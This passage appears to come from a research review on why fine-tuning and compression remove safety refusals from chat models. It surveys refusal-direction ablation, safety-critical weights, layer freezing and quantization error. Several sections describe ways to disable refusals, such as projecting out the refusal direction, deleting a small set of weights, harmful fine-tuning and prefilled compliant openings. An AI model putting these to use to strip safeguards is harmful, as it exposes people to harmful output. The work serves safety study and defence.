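Qi and colleagues apply their other remedy earlier, during safety training, to make refusal deeper. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal in the usual way. The other half, they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, to train the model to break off and refuse. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's own answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

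Llama-2-7B-Chat became much harder to get to comply with harmful requests. When the attack supplied 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. For GCG, an attack that automatically searches for text to add to the request, the rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, barely changed, going from 46.3% to 46.6%.

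Resistance to fine-tuning improved far less. Qi and colleagues report that the deeper model lost somewhat less safety in benign training, but that harmful training still broke it. Bach and colleagues found a larger benefit in the benign case. After LoRA training on the everyday instructions in Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 21.4 for harmfulness without recovery training and 4.4 with it. (They call the score a rejection rate but treat lower values as better.)

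This is a problem for the shallow-decision version. If lack of depth were the only weakness, a model that can refuse forty tokens into a harmful answer should also resist harmful training. But harmful examples reward compliance at every token, so training on them can also undo refusal deeper in the reply. Depth seems to protect a model much better against a bad opening, or against training that disturbs openings by accident, than against training that rewards compliance.

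### The refusal direction

Researchers cannot tell from token probabilities whether a model no longer recognises harm or recognises it and answers anyway. To distinguish the two, they examine the model's activations, usually using the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) applies the same method to compressed models and describes each step.

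They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and computed the difference of average activations separately at each layer $l$ and at each token position $i$ between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average for harmful instructions and $\nu$ the average for harmless ones. This gives one candidate direction for every combination of layer and position. Two averages will always differ somewhat, so a candidate means nothing until it passes a test. Using 32 further instructions of each kind, they checked how well removing the candidate stopped refusals of harmful requests and how well adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. They kept the candidate that did best.

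Removal takes an activation $x$ and subtracts its component along the direction, $x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x)$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The software does this at every layer and token position. Addition is $x' = x + r$ at the layer where the direction was found. Someone with access to the weights can also build the removal into them permanently. Arditi's team writes in their post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that this jailbreaks a model without any fine-tuning.

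These interventions show that the component along $r$ controls refusal, but not what it represents. The harmful instructions in the sample are also the ones the model is about to refuse, so the difference of averages mixes recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Choosing the candidate by its effect on refusal probably favours the decision. The method also doesn't show that the model decides at the layer where researchers find $r$. Zhong (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, locates the final control over refusal in late layers, after the layers that compute refusal, and finds that this control also depends on the persona the model has adopted. A model could therefore fail to refuse even if its refusal direction is intact.

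### Inside a model after benign fine-tuning

*When Safety Routing Breaks* describes this kind of failure. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 25 gradient steps on 100 examples from the Alpaca instruction set. ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen. In two versions of Llama with extra safety training, it rose from 0% to 59.6% and 85.7%.

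Those are very large losses for benign training, and they depend on the training method. With LoRA and the same 100 examples, ASR was only 2.4% in Llama and 4.5% in Qwen. Full training also damaged Llama's general ability, lowering its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen's score fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7%, so Qwen is the clearer case of a loss specific to safety.

Training examples that happen to resemble harmful ones explain only part of the loss of safety. The team picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those from training on harmful examples. Llama's ASR after training on them was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for randomly chosen examples.

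To see what had changed inside, the team studied a Llama model with about 10,000 extra safety examples, before and after benign training. One measure was sharpness. For each of 100 harmful requests they computed $g_i$, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to one block of weights. The sharpness of the block is

$$\lambda = \max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (v^{\top} g_i)^2 ,$$

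which is large if a small step in some direction $v$ would strongly change the probability of refusing. In the last layer's output matrix, benign training made this number 11.2 times as large. The same measure for science questions, taken on a model trained to answer them, rose by a factor of about 1.2. The team concludes that benign training leaves the path from recognition to refusal easily disturbed in the final layers.

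The gradient of $\log p$ is small when $p$ is close to 1 and usually grows as $p$ falls, so a model that has stopped refusing will tend to show more sharpness on refusals, whatever made it stop. The size of the increase is therefore less informative than the contrast between layers. Sharpness kept falling in the middle layers while it rose at the end of the network.

Another measure, the logit lens, takes the activation after each layer, just before the reply begins, and converts it into token scores as if that layer were the last. The team subtracted the highest score among compliant opening tokens from the highest among refusal tokens. In the safety-trained model, the difference became positive near the output. After benign training, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. The model still had a tendency to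 refuse, but its tendency to answer was stronger. This fits Qi and colleagues' account well, since almost every Alpaca example trains a model to begin with an answer.

The team also replaced the fine-tuned model's last-layer activation with the safety-trained model's, which restored 96.9% of the original difference between the refusal and compliance scores. They treat this as evidence that the final layer causes the failure, but the evidence is weak because that activation carries the results of every earlier change. Only a normalisation step and the conversion to token scores come after it, so copying it should restore nearly all of the difference wherever the damage is.

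Guo and colleagues showed that refusals are easy to bring back. Ten safety examples returned ASR to 0% in a model trained on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough for a model trained on 5,000. Without any retraining, starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. They infer that the models still recognize harm. The opening-phrase result can't show that, because Qi and colleagues got a similar drop from base models that had never had safety training. Relearning from ten examples is better evidence, but it too might draw on what pretraining taught the model about harmful requests.

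### Inside compressed models

Chhabra and Khalili computed a new refusal direction in each of nine compressed copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In every copy, one direction still controlled refusal. In the Llama-2 copies, removing that direction made the models comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The reported results for Llama-3 were similar.

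They then compared each new direction with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table also gives ASR (%) on 100 harmful requests, with and without an adversarial suffix. They measured ASR for the pruned copies but not the quantized ones. They tried calibrating Wanda on ordinary instructions and on harmful requests with refusals.

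| Model | Compression | Cosine with original direction | ASR, plain | ASR, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | none | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| | LLM.int8() (8-bit) | 0.996 | – | – |
| | AWQ | 0.996 | – | – |
| | Wanda, refusals | 0.351 | 17 | 13 |
| | Wanda, ordinary text | 0.539 | 17 | 24 |
| | Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | LLM.int8() (8-bit) | 0.990 | – | – |
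| | AWQ | 0.994 | – | – |
| | Wanda, refusals | 0.732 | 1 | 4 |
| | Wanda, ordinary text | 0.902 | 4 | 13 |

Quantization turned the refusal direction by only 5 to 8 degrees, while pruning half the weights turned it by 26 to 70. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this difference explains why pruned models lose safety and quantized models stay safe.

Their own figures give little support to that explanation. On Llama-2, Wanda calibrated on refusals turned the direction almost as far as magnitude pruning did, yet plain ASR was 17% with Wanda and 60% with magnitude pruning. On both models, the Wanda copy that kept the direction closer to the original had the higher ASR under suffix attacks. The angles are also hard to compare, because in four of the five pruned copies the best direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original model. Directions from different places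 in a network can differ even if compression has damaged nothing. In the one copy where the place stayed the same, the cosine was 0.902.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* studies models that process images as well as text. It reports that pruning rotates and weakens internal features, whereas quantization alters the circuits more but leaves the surviving features better aligned with the originals. A rotated feature can still work if the layers that read it have changed to match, which would explain how a pruned model can have a very different refusal direction and still refuse.

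The high cosines for quantized models show that the direction hasn't turned. They don't show that harmful requests still move activations as far along it, or that later layers still respond to that movement. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved one model's activations back along the direction, but other changes to the weights moved them nearly as far without making the model more compliant.

Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned models by adjusting one layer so that its output had a larger component along the original refusal direction. This cut successful suffix attacks on one pruned Llama-2 by 41%, from 24 in 100 to about 14. In the magnitude-pruned copy, plain ASR fell by a fifth, from 60% to about 48%. Weakening the refusal signal is therefore probably part of what pruning does, but the repair did not restore most of the lost refusals.

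Moderate compression sometimes strengthens refusal. *Compressed but Compromised?* reports that pruning 10% to 30% of the weights, or quantizing to as few as 4 bits, made models more resistant to jailbreaks, and that only heavier compression made them less resistant.

Which models lose refusal may depend on details of the quantizer. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou explain why rounding the key–value cache weakened refusal more in some models than in others. In any activation, a few channels (single coordinates) hold values far larger than the rest, and the quantizer's range has to cover these outliers. According to Xu and colleagues, whether refusal collapses depends on whether the channels that carry it overlap with the outliers. The damage would then depend on where a particular model happens to store its refusal signal. Their experiments did not quantize the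 weights, so the explanation may not apply to ordinary 4-bit copies.

### Recognition, decision or opening words?

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning mainly affects the opening words of a response and the late stage of the decision that produces them. Holding the first five tokens in place prevented most of the damage from harmful training, which would be surprising if that training had mainly destroyed the model's ability to recognise harm. The logit-lens results show a similar pattern after benign training, but they measure a leaning towards refusal words. The claim that recognition survives therefore still depends mostly on evidence of how quickly models relearn to refuse.

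Qi and colleagues measured, position by position, how fine-tuning changes a model's replies, but researchers have not done the same for quantization in a model that lost many refusals. Two studies that Kaya summarises come closest. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found across sixteen models that quantization shrinks the margins by which a model prefers one choice to another. Razan and Shivam (2026) looked at the first token of the reply and found that the refusals most likely to be lost were those the original model favoured most weakly. Both results suggest that quantization can change a close decision at the start of the reply. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also overturns refusals that the original model gave with near certainty.

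Some of the damage from rounding also occurs after the opening. In Kaya's tests, when 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B and the original were given the same first eight tokens of a compliant response, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content more often. 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B differed from its original only when it wrote its own opening.

Park, Kim and Lee (2026) also studied forced openings in *Quantization Breaks the Format*. As Kaya describes it, they wrote compliant openings into the model's turn in GGUF copies, and at 2 bits the failures came mostly from the smallest models. The title refers to the chat format, the markers that tell a model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. A model that handles those markers badly may continue the text without treating the request as something to accept or refuse. That would be a more basic failure than a weakened refusal, and it is plausible because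 2-bit rounding does so much general damage to very small models.

An experiment that takes fairly little compute could settle much of this. The original model would write the first five tokens of each reply, and a compressed model that has clearly lost refusals would continue from there. If the refusals return, compression had damaged the opening, as harmful fine-tuning does. If they don't, the damage lies further along, and a defence that protects only the opening would not help. Having the compressed model write the opening and the original continue would show whether a bad opening is enough to cause the loss of refusals.

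## Do both damage the same small set of weights?

According to the few-weights version of the shared-fragility hypothesis, compression and fine-tuning both remove safety training by changing the same small set of safety-critical weights. This is a stronger claim than saying that refusal depends on one narrow step in the model's computation, because that step could involve billions of weights. Researchers have found small sets of safety-critical weights in a few models, and deleting them stops the models from refusing. There is much less evidence that fine-tuning or ordinary compression removes safety training by changing those weights.

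### How researchers find safety-critical weights

Wei and colleagues borrowed a score called SNIP from research on pruning. If $L(x)$ is the model's loss on a reply $x$, the score of a weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_x \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right| .$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, so multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 gets the same score, 0.01, as a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.2. The team computed every score twice for Llama-2-7B-Chat, once on the model's own refusals of 420 harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions with their answers.

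A weight can score high on refusals without being specific to safety. When the team deleted the highest-scoring weights, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is no better than guessing, which would score roughly 0.38 because three of the tasks offer two answers and three offer about four. Writing a refusal also takes grammar and comprehension, and the highest-scoring weights were mostly used for those.

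The team therefore selected the weights that rank high for refusals but not for ordinary replies. Deleting these weights, less than 3% of the total, raised ASR from about zero to over 90%, while average accuracy stayed above 0.50. Results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model were similar. The loss of ordinary ability may not be negligible, though. If guessing scores 0.38, a fall from 0.58 to 0.50 removes about two-fifths of the model's accuracy above guessing.

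Wei and colleagues also looked for safety in low-rank components. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 is a sum of up to 4,096 simple matrices, called ranks, each of which writes to one direction in the layer's output. The part they remove is

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi_u)\,\Pi_s W,$$

where $\Pi_s$ keeps the output directions that matter most for refusals, and $I - \Pi_u$ takes out everything that lies along the directions most important for ordinary replies. About 2.5% of the ranks were enough to break refusal. This separation was cleaner than the one for single weights. In one case accuracy stayed at 0.58 while ASR reached 71% on plain requests and 97% with an adversarial suffix.

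### Fine-tuning works even when these weights stay fixed

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing these weights preserves refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples and froze a growing share of the weights, starting with the most safety-critical. The table gives ASR (%) after training.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
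| none | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 19.2% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing about 10% of the weights, over three times as many as were needed in the deletion experiment, made no difference. Freezing two-thirds of them more than halved the attack success rate after fine-tuning on 10 examples, but lowered it by only five points after 100. Even the improvement at 10 examples is hard to attribute to safety-critical weights, because freezing any two-thirds of the weights leaves fewer for fine-tuning to change, and the experiment didn't test freezing randomly chosen weights.

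This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. Deleting the weights shows that refusal needs them, but refusal can also fail while they are intact. Suppose a harmful request gives refusal a score of 5 and compliance a score of 3, and the model follows the higher one. Deleting the safety-critical weights might lower refusal to 1. Fine-tuning could instead leave refusal at 5 and use other weights to raise compliance to 7. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the old mechanism. The logit-lens results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* fit this explanation, because compliance overtook refusal without erasing it.

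### A study in which freezing helped

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reach the opposite conclusion about freezing. They hypothesize that safety training teaches a model little more than whether to fulfill or refuse a request, plus a few stock refusals, and that a small number of units should be enough for this.

They score whole units (neurons and channels) and use no gradients. A unit's score is

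$$I_j = \operatorname{Var}(x_j)\,\lVert W_{:,j} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_j$ is the unit's activation and $W_{:,j}$ the weights through which it affects the next step. A unit scores high if its activation varies a lot across the data and its outgoing weights are large. Li and Kim compute this on refusals and on ordinary text, and call the units with the largest difference safety-critical. These made up 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing them raised ASR without a system prompt from 18% to 84% in Llama-2 and from 29% to 93% in Llama-3, and average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 1.3 and 3.6 points. Most of the remaining units, about 71% of the total in Llama-2, were "complex", meaning that they served both safety and ordinary tasks.

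For the freezing test, they fine-tuned both models on benign data and had GPT-4 rate the replies to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies rated highly harmful.

| Model and training data | Original | Nothing frozen | Safety-critical units and top 6% of complex units frozen | Safety-critical and all complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
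| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

The stronger setting prevented about a fifth to three-quarters of the increase, with little or no loss on ordinary tasks. Li and Kim doubled the training passes for the frozen models, so they learned the new data at least as well as the others.

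But neither setting freezes only the safety-critical units. The stronger one freezes about 72% of Llama-2's units, close to the largest share that Wei and colleagues froze. Li and Kim argue that the benefit comes from freezing the right units, because LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and still did more damage. That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because LoRA doesn't keep most of the model fixed. The few parameters it trains alter whole weight matrices. Freezing an equal number of other units would have been a better control.

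Without freezing, fine-tuning also did very different amounts of damage in the two studies. Both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and checked its replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for refusal phrases. With nothing frozen, ASR was 94% after 100 examples in Wei and colleagues' experiment and 5.3% in Li and Kim's. Training settings probably explain much of this difference, since Kim and colleagues found that they strongly affect benign fine-tuning. Li and Kim were protecting a model that had lost little of its safety, and Wei and colleagues also found that freezing helped most where the training was lightest.

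### The damage moves elsewhere

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested light and heavy training in the same experiments, on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They studied layers instead of single weights, and trained with LoRA on up to 100 harmful examples.

To find the damage, they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's, at every token. If the fine-tuned model then refuses, its later layers can still turn the original's activations into a refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, refusal returned once they replaced the activations at about layer 15 to 17.

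They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training. The original model refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests, and the new one refused at most 1%. This time refusal returned only when they replaced the activations at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved up by at least ten layers. The other five models also refused almost nothing after the same training. Changing the upper layers wasn't necessary either, since training only the lowest four layers reduced refusal to between 0% and 32% in all six models.

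Freezing worked when there was less harmful data. In Llama, refusal stayed near its original level after five harmful examples and still held after ten, but not after 25. After training on a mixed set of 100 examples, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% were. In the four models tested with very few examples, freezing these layers also preserved more refusals on average than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. So the choice of layers matters when training is light, which is probably why Li and Kim saw a benefit. With more training, the model loses refusal through changes to whichever weights aren't frozen.

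Counting refusals slightly understates the effect of freezing at 100 examples. Freezing cut the share of OLMo-2-13B's replies that the Llama Guard 3 classifier rated unsafe from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, depending on the training run. The classifier rated more answers as safe even though they contained no refusal phrase, and two-thirds of those answers included an explicit legal or ethical warning. In Llama, the share of unsafe replies hardly fell.

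### Is there a separate safety region at all?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) doubt that safety occupies its own part of the weights. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and took the largest directions of that difference as a candidate "safety subspace". They repeated this with models they had trained only on safe replies.

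They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and measured how much of each update $D$ fell inside the subspace:

$$E_k = \frac{\lVert P_k D \rVert^2}{\lVert D \rVert^2},$$

where $P_k$ projects onto the top $k$ directions. If these directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have a larger share there than the mathematical one. The shares were about equal, and no larger than in random subspaces of the same size. Changes inside the subspace did have somewhat more effect than changes elsewhere, but they improved mathematics as well as increasing harmfulness. The extra effect could be slight. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the part of the harmful update in the top three-quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random choices.

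Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay in the subspace. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced accuracy in mathematics, and did so faster than removing random directions. When they compared whole updates, the harmful and mathematical ones overlapped more with each other than either did with the change from base to chat model. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

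This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' results. Ponkshe and colleagues look at the largest changes that chat training makes, and most of what a base model learns in that training is how to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues look for what is left after subtracting everything important to ordinary tasks. Before that subtraction, they also found that safety and ordinary ability fell together. A component that makes up a few percent of a matrix could easily be missing from its largest directions. Safety has no large region of its own, but a small remainder affects refusal much more than other tasks.

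Ponkshe and colleagues extend their claim to activations, where harmful and mathematical prompts vary along overlapping directions. But two groups can vary along the same directions and still have different averages, and the refusal direction comes from that difference in averages. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the original models' activations and applied it to the same models after harmful fine-tuning. It ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 75% to nearly 100% of the time. Base models with no safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their chat versions, so most of the ability to separate them comes from pretraining.

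Gradients provide some further evidence that refusal depends on few directions. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the strongest direction in each block of weights accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. But refusals mostly open with the same few phrases, while answers to science questions vary. Similar target texts produce similar gradients, so part of this concentration may come from the wording of refusals rather than from how the model stores them.

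### Why compression can miss these weights

Plain rounding treats safety-critical weights like any others. By the same estimate that underlies the SNIP score, it changes the loss on refusals by about

$$\sum_{ij} D_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the rounding error. Each term is usually far smaller than it would be for deletion, and because the errors go both ways, many terms cancel. A model can therefore depend heavily on a set of weights and still refuse after someone rounds them all to 4 bits. But if the values are 0.1 apart at 4 bits, they are 0.5 apart at 2 bits, and an error can reach 0.25. That is much closer to deletion, for safety-critical weights and for all the others.

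Pruning deletes weights, and calibration on ordinary text should make it more likely to delete those that only refusal needs. But it can still keep some of the weights that Wei and colleagues class as safety-critical. Their subtraction removes from the safety-critical set only the weights that rank highest for ordinary replies. A weight just below that cut-off can stay in the set and still rank well above the median, so a method that deletes the lower half will keep it.

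Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat show how much the choice of weights matters. Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights with Wanda, calibrated on ordinary text, and ASR on plain requests hardly changed. Wei and colleagues raised it above 90% by removing a chosen 3%. They also found that removing the weights with the lowest safety scores made the model slightly more resistant to attack, which may help explain why moderate pruning sometimes strengthens refusal. Li and Kim removed the 14.8% of units that mattered least for safety or utility, and ASR without a system prompt rose by only one percentage point.

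### Which layers are sensitive to compression?

None of this excludes the possibility that safety-critical weights are to blame in the compressed models that do lose refusals. Liu and colleagues come closest to testing that. They rounded one layer at a time, left the rest of the model alone, and measured how much the loss on safety data rose:

$$S_{\text{quant}}(\ell) = L(W \text{ with layer } \ell \text{ rounded}) - L(W).$$

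They did the same with random noise, added the two results, and compared the most sensitive layers with those that ranked highest by two pruning scores, SNIP and Wanda.

| Model | SNIP | Wanda | Most sensitive to noise and rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (layers 0–31) | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 28, 29, 30, 31 | 12, 24, 29, 31 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct (layers 0–27) | 17, 18, 19 | 25, 26, 27 | 11, 12, 19 |

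The rankings mostly disagree, as Liu and colleagues point out, but they partly overlap. In Llama, the sensitive layers include two of Wanda's four and none of SNIP's. In Qwen, they include one of SNIP's three and none of Wanda's. The two pruning scores have no layer in common in either model, so which layers count as "important for safety" depends a good deal on the score. Wanda's layers are exactly the last ones in both models, which may reflect larger activations near the output more than refusal.

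Fine-tuning doesn't always damage the same layers either. SNIP's layers in Llama-3 are close to where Lee and colleagues located the damage from harmful LoRA training in Llama-3.1, a closely related model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that benign training had its sharpest effect in the last layer, 31, which is also among the layers Liu and colleagues found sensitive to noise and rounding. So compression may have more in common with benign than with harmful fine-tuning, but one shared layer is weak evidence, especially because the last layer directly affects every token the model writes.

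Layer rankings are also a coarse test of a claim about single weights. Wei and colleagues choose weights within each row of each matrix, so their safety-critical set is spread through the whole network, and rounding could damage it even in a layer with a low average score. A more direct test is to compress a model while keeping the safety-critical weights at 16 bits, as some defences do.

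## Is any disturbance of the weights enough, or does its direction matter?

Direction matters for weight changes the size of 4-bit rounding. Different errors of that size can make a model comply more, comply less or behave much as before. The strict form of the narrow-basin version, in which a model stops refusing once its weights have moved far enough in any direction, is therefore wrong at this scale. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a more consistent direction than rounding does, which is probably the main reason it removes refusal more reliably.

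### Length and direction

Suppose a model's reply to a request $x$ depends on which of two openings it prefers. Its refusal margin is

$$m(W) = \log p(\text{refusing opening} \mid x) - \log p(\text{compliant opening} \mid x),$$

and it refuses when the margin is positive. If compression or fine-tuning changes the weights from $W$ to $W + D$, the new margin is approximately

$$m(W + D) \approx m(W) + g^{\top} D + \tfrac{1}{2} D^{\top} H D.$$

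Here $g$ is the gradient of the margin, the direction in which it rises fastest, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

The first-order term, $g^{\top} D$, is the length of $g$ times the length of $D$ times the cosine of the angle between them. The squares of a direction's cosines with $n$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 3 billion weights, that is about 1/55,000. The first-order term for a random change is therefore typically about 1/55,000 the size of the term for an equally long change along $g$.

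Rounding errors can make up part of this difference because their total length is large. In the 4-bit copies that Kaya tested, the error was about 9% of the size of the weights. If a typical weight is 0.02, the typical error is 0.0019, and the whole error over 3 billion weights has a length of about 100. But if its direction is random, its component along $g$ is only about 0.0019. A training update of length 1 aimed along $g$ would change the margin roughly 500 times as much.

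Training steps can also add up. If 100 steps each lower the margin by the same amount, together they lower it 100 times as much as one step. The effects of 100 random steps partly cancel, so they typically add up to only 10 times the effect of one.

Reversing $D$ reverses the sign of the first-order term but leaves the curvature term, $\tfrac{1}{2} D^{\top} H D$, unchanged. Doubling $D$ doubles the first-order term but quadruples the curvature term. Over many random draws of $D$, the first-order effects average to zero, but the curvature effects need not. If safety training has left the model near a peak of refusal, nearly every small change to the weights reduces refusal, so random changes reduce it on average. Applying a rounding error in reverse, or at a different size, should therefore show which term matters more.

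### Same-sized errors in different patterns

Kaya first looked for shifts in three small chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B), then ran this test on two of them. He set the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data. In each comparison, he gave the original model and a changed copy the same prompts. In the forced-start condition, the models continued from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. In the free-start condition, they wrote their own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts.

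The 8-bit copies served as a baseline. Each original model gave identical text when run twice, but its 8-bit copy reproduced only 7% to 35% of the forced-start replies exactly. Even so, the rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 points in any model. Kaya therefore looked for a net change across all prompts.

He found two significant shifts at 4 bits, in opposite directions. With a forced start, the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content rose 6.2 points, from 18.0% for the original model to 24.2%. Measured with human labels, the rise was 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. The other four combinations of model and setting showed no significant shift after correction for multiple tests.

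The 4-bit Llama had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak was also 5.7 points higher, though this comparison was exploratory. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) finds similarly mixed effects on harmless requests. At 4 bits, needless refusals rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Averaged over all the models tested, they rose by only half a point.

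To test whether the pattern of the rounding error $E$ mattered, and not only its size, Kaya took $E$ from each of the two models that had shifted and built other errors of the same length. Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights for three copies, used Gaussian noise for three more, and used $W - E$ instead of $W + E$ for another. Two further copies had half the real error and twice the real error. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in points.

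| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

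These results fit a mainly first-order effect. Halving the error roughly halved the shift, and doubling it produced somewhat less than double the shift. The mirror images moved the estimates the other way, though neither shift was clearly different from zero. Averaging the real and mirrored shifts cancels the first-order part and leaves an estimate of the rest, which is −3.3 points for Llama and +1.6 for Qwen. Curvature could therefore account for up to a third of Llama's shift.

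Likelihood on ordinary text responded more like the curvature term. Kaya measured how well each copy predicted the original's own replies to harmless prompts. For Qwen, the loss was 0.033 nats (units of log-probability) per token with half the error, 0.144 with the real error and 0.855 with twice the error. The mirror image's loss was 0.131, almost as much as the real copy's. The original is already close to the best predictor of its own replies, so almost any change makes the predictions worse, but small changes do very little harm.

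Likelihood checks can miss a change in refusal because rounding error has a second-order effect on likelihood but a first-order effect on compliance. As the error shrinks, the shift in compliance can remain noticeable after the likelihood loss has nearly vanished. Halving Llama's rounding error cut the likelihood loss from 0.038 to 0.005 nats but reduced the shift in compliance only from 10.3 to 5.8 points.

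Movement along the refusal direction didn't reliably predict Qwen's behaviour, and it was a poor guide to Llama's too. Doubling the rounding error produced Llama's largest fall in compliance, even though it moved the model's activations away from refusal. A single internal measurement is apparently not enough to tell which copies are less safe.

### Is rounding just one random draw?

The six random errors shifted Llama's refusal by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Three of them had 95% intervals that excluded zero, so the shifts were not all measurement noise. A single random error can shift refusal noticeably, even though the average over many is close to zero. So the real rounding error might be just another draw from the same distribution.

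A rough calculation suggests this is possible. The six Llama draws have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, so the real shift is 1.8 standard deviations from their average. Allowing for the small sample, about one new draw in seven would be at least that far away. For Qwen, the real shift is 2.8 standard deviations from the average, and about one new draw in twenty would be at least that far away. Kaya ran the full set of controls only on the two combinations that had already shown shifts, so we should expect those shifts to be larger than average.

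Kaya calls both shifts specific to the rounding error. His controls do show that neither model shifts the same way under every disturbance of that size. But mirroring a random error should also reverse its effect, so the mirror test doesn't show that rounding is special. Mirroring and scaling the random errors too would help test his claim, as would drawing dozens more of them.

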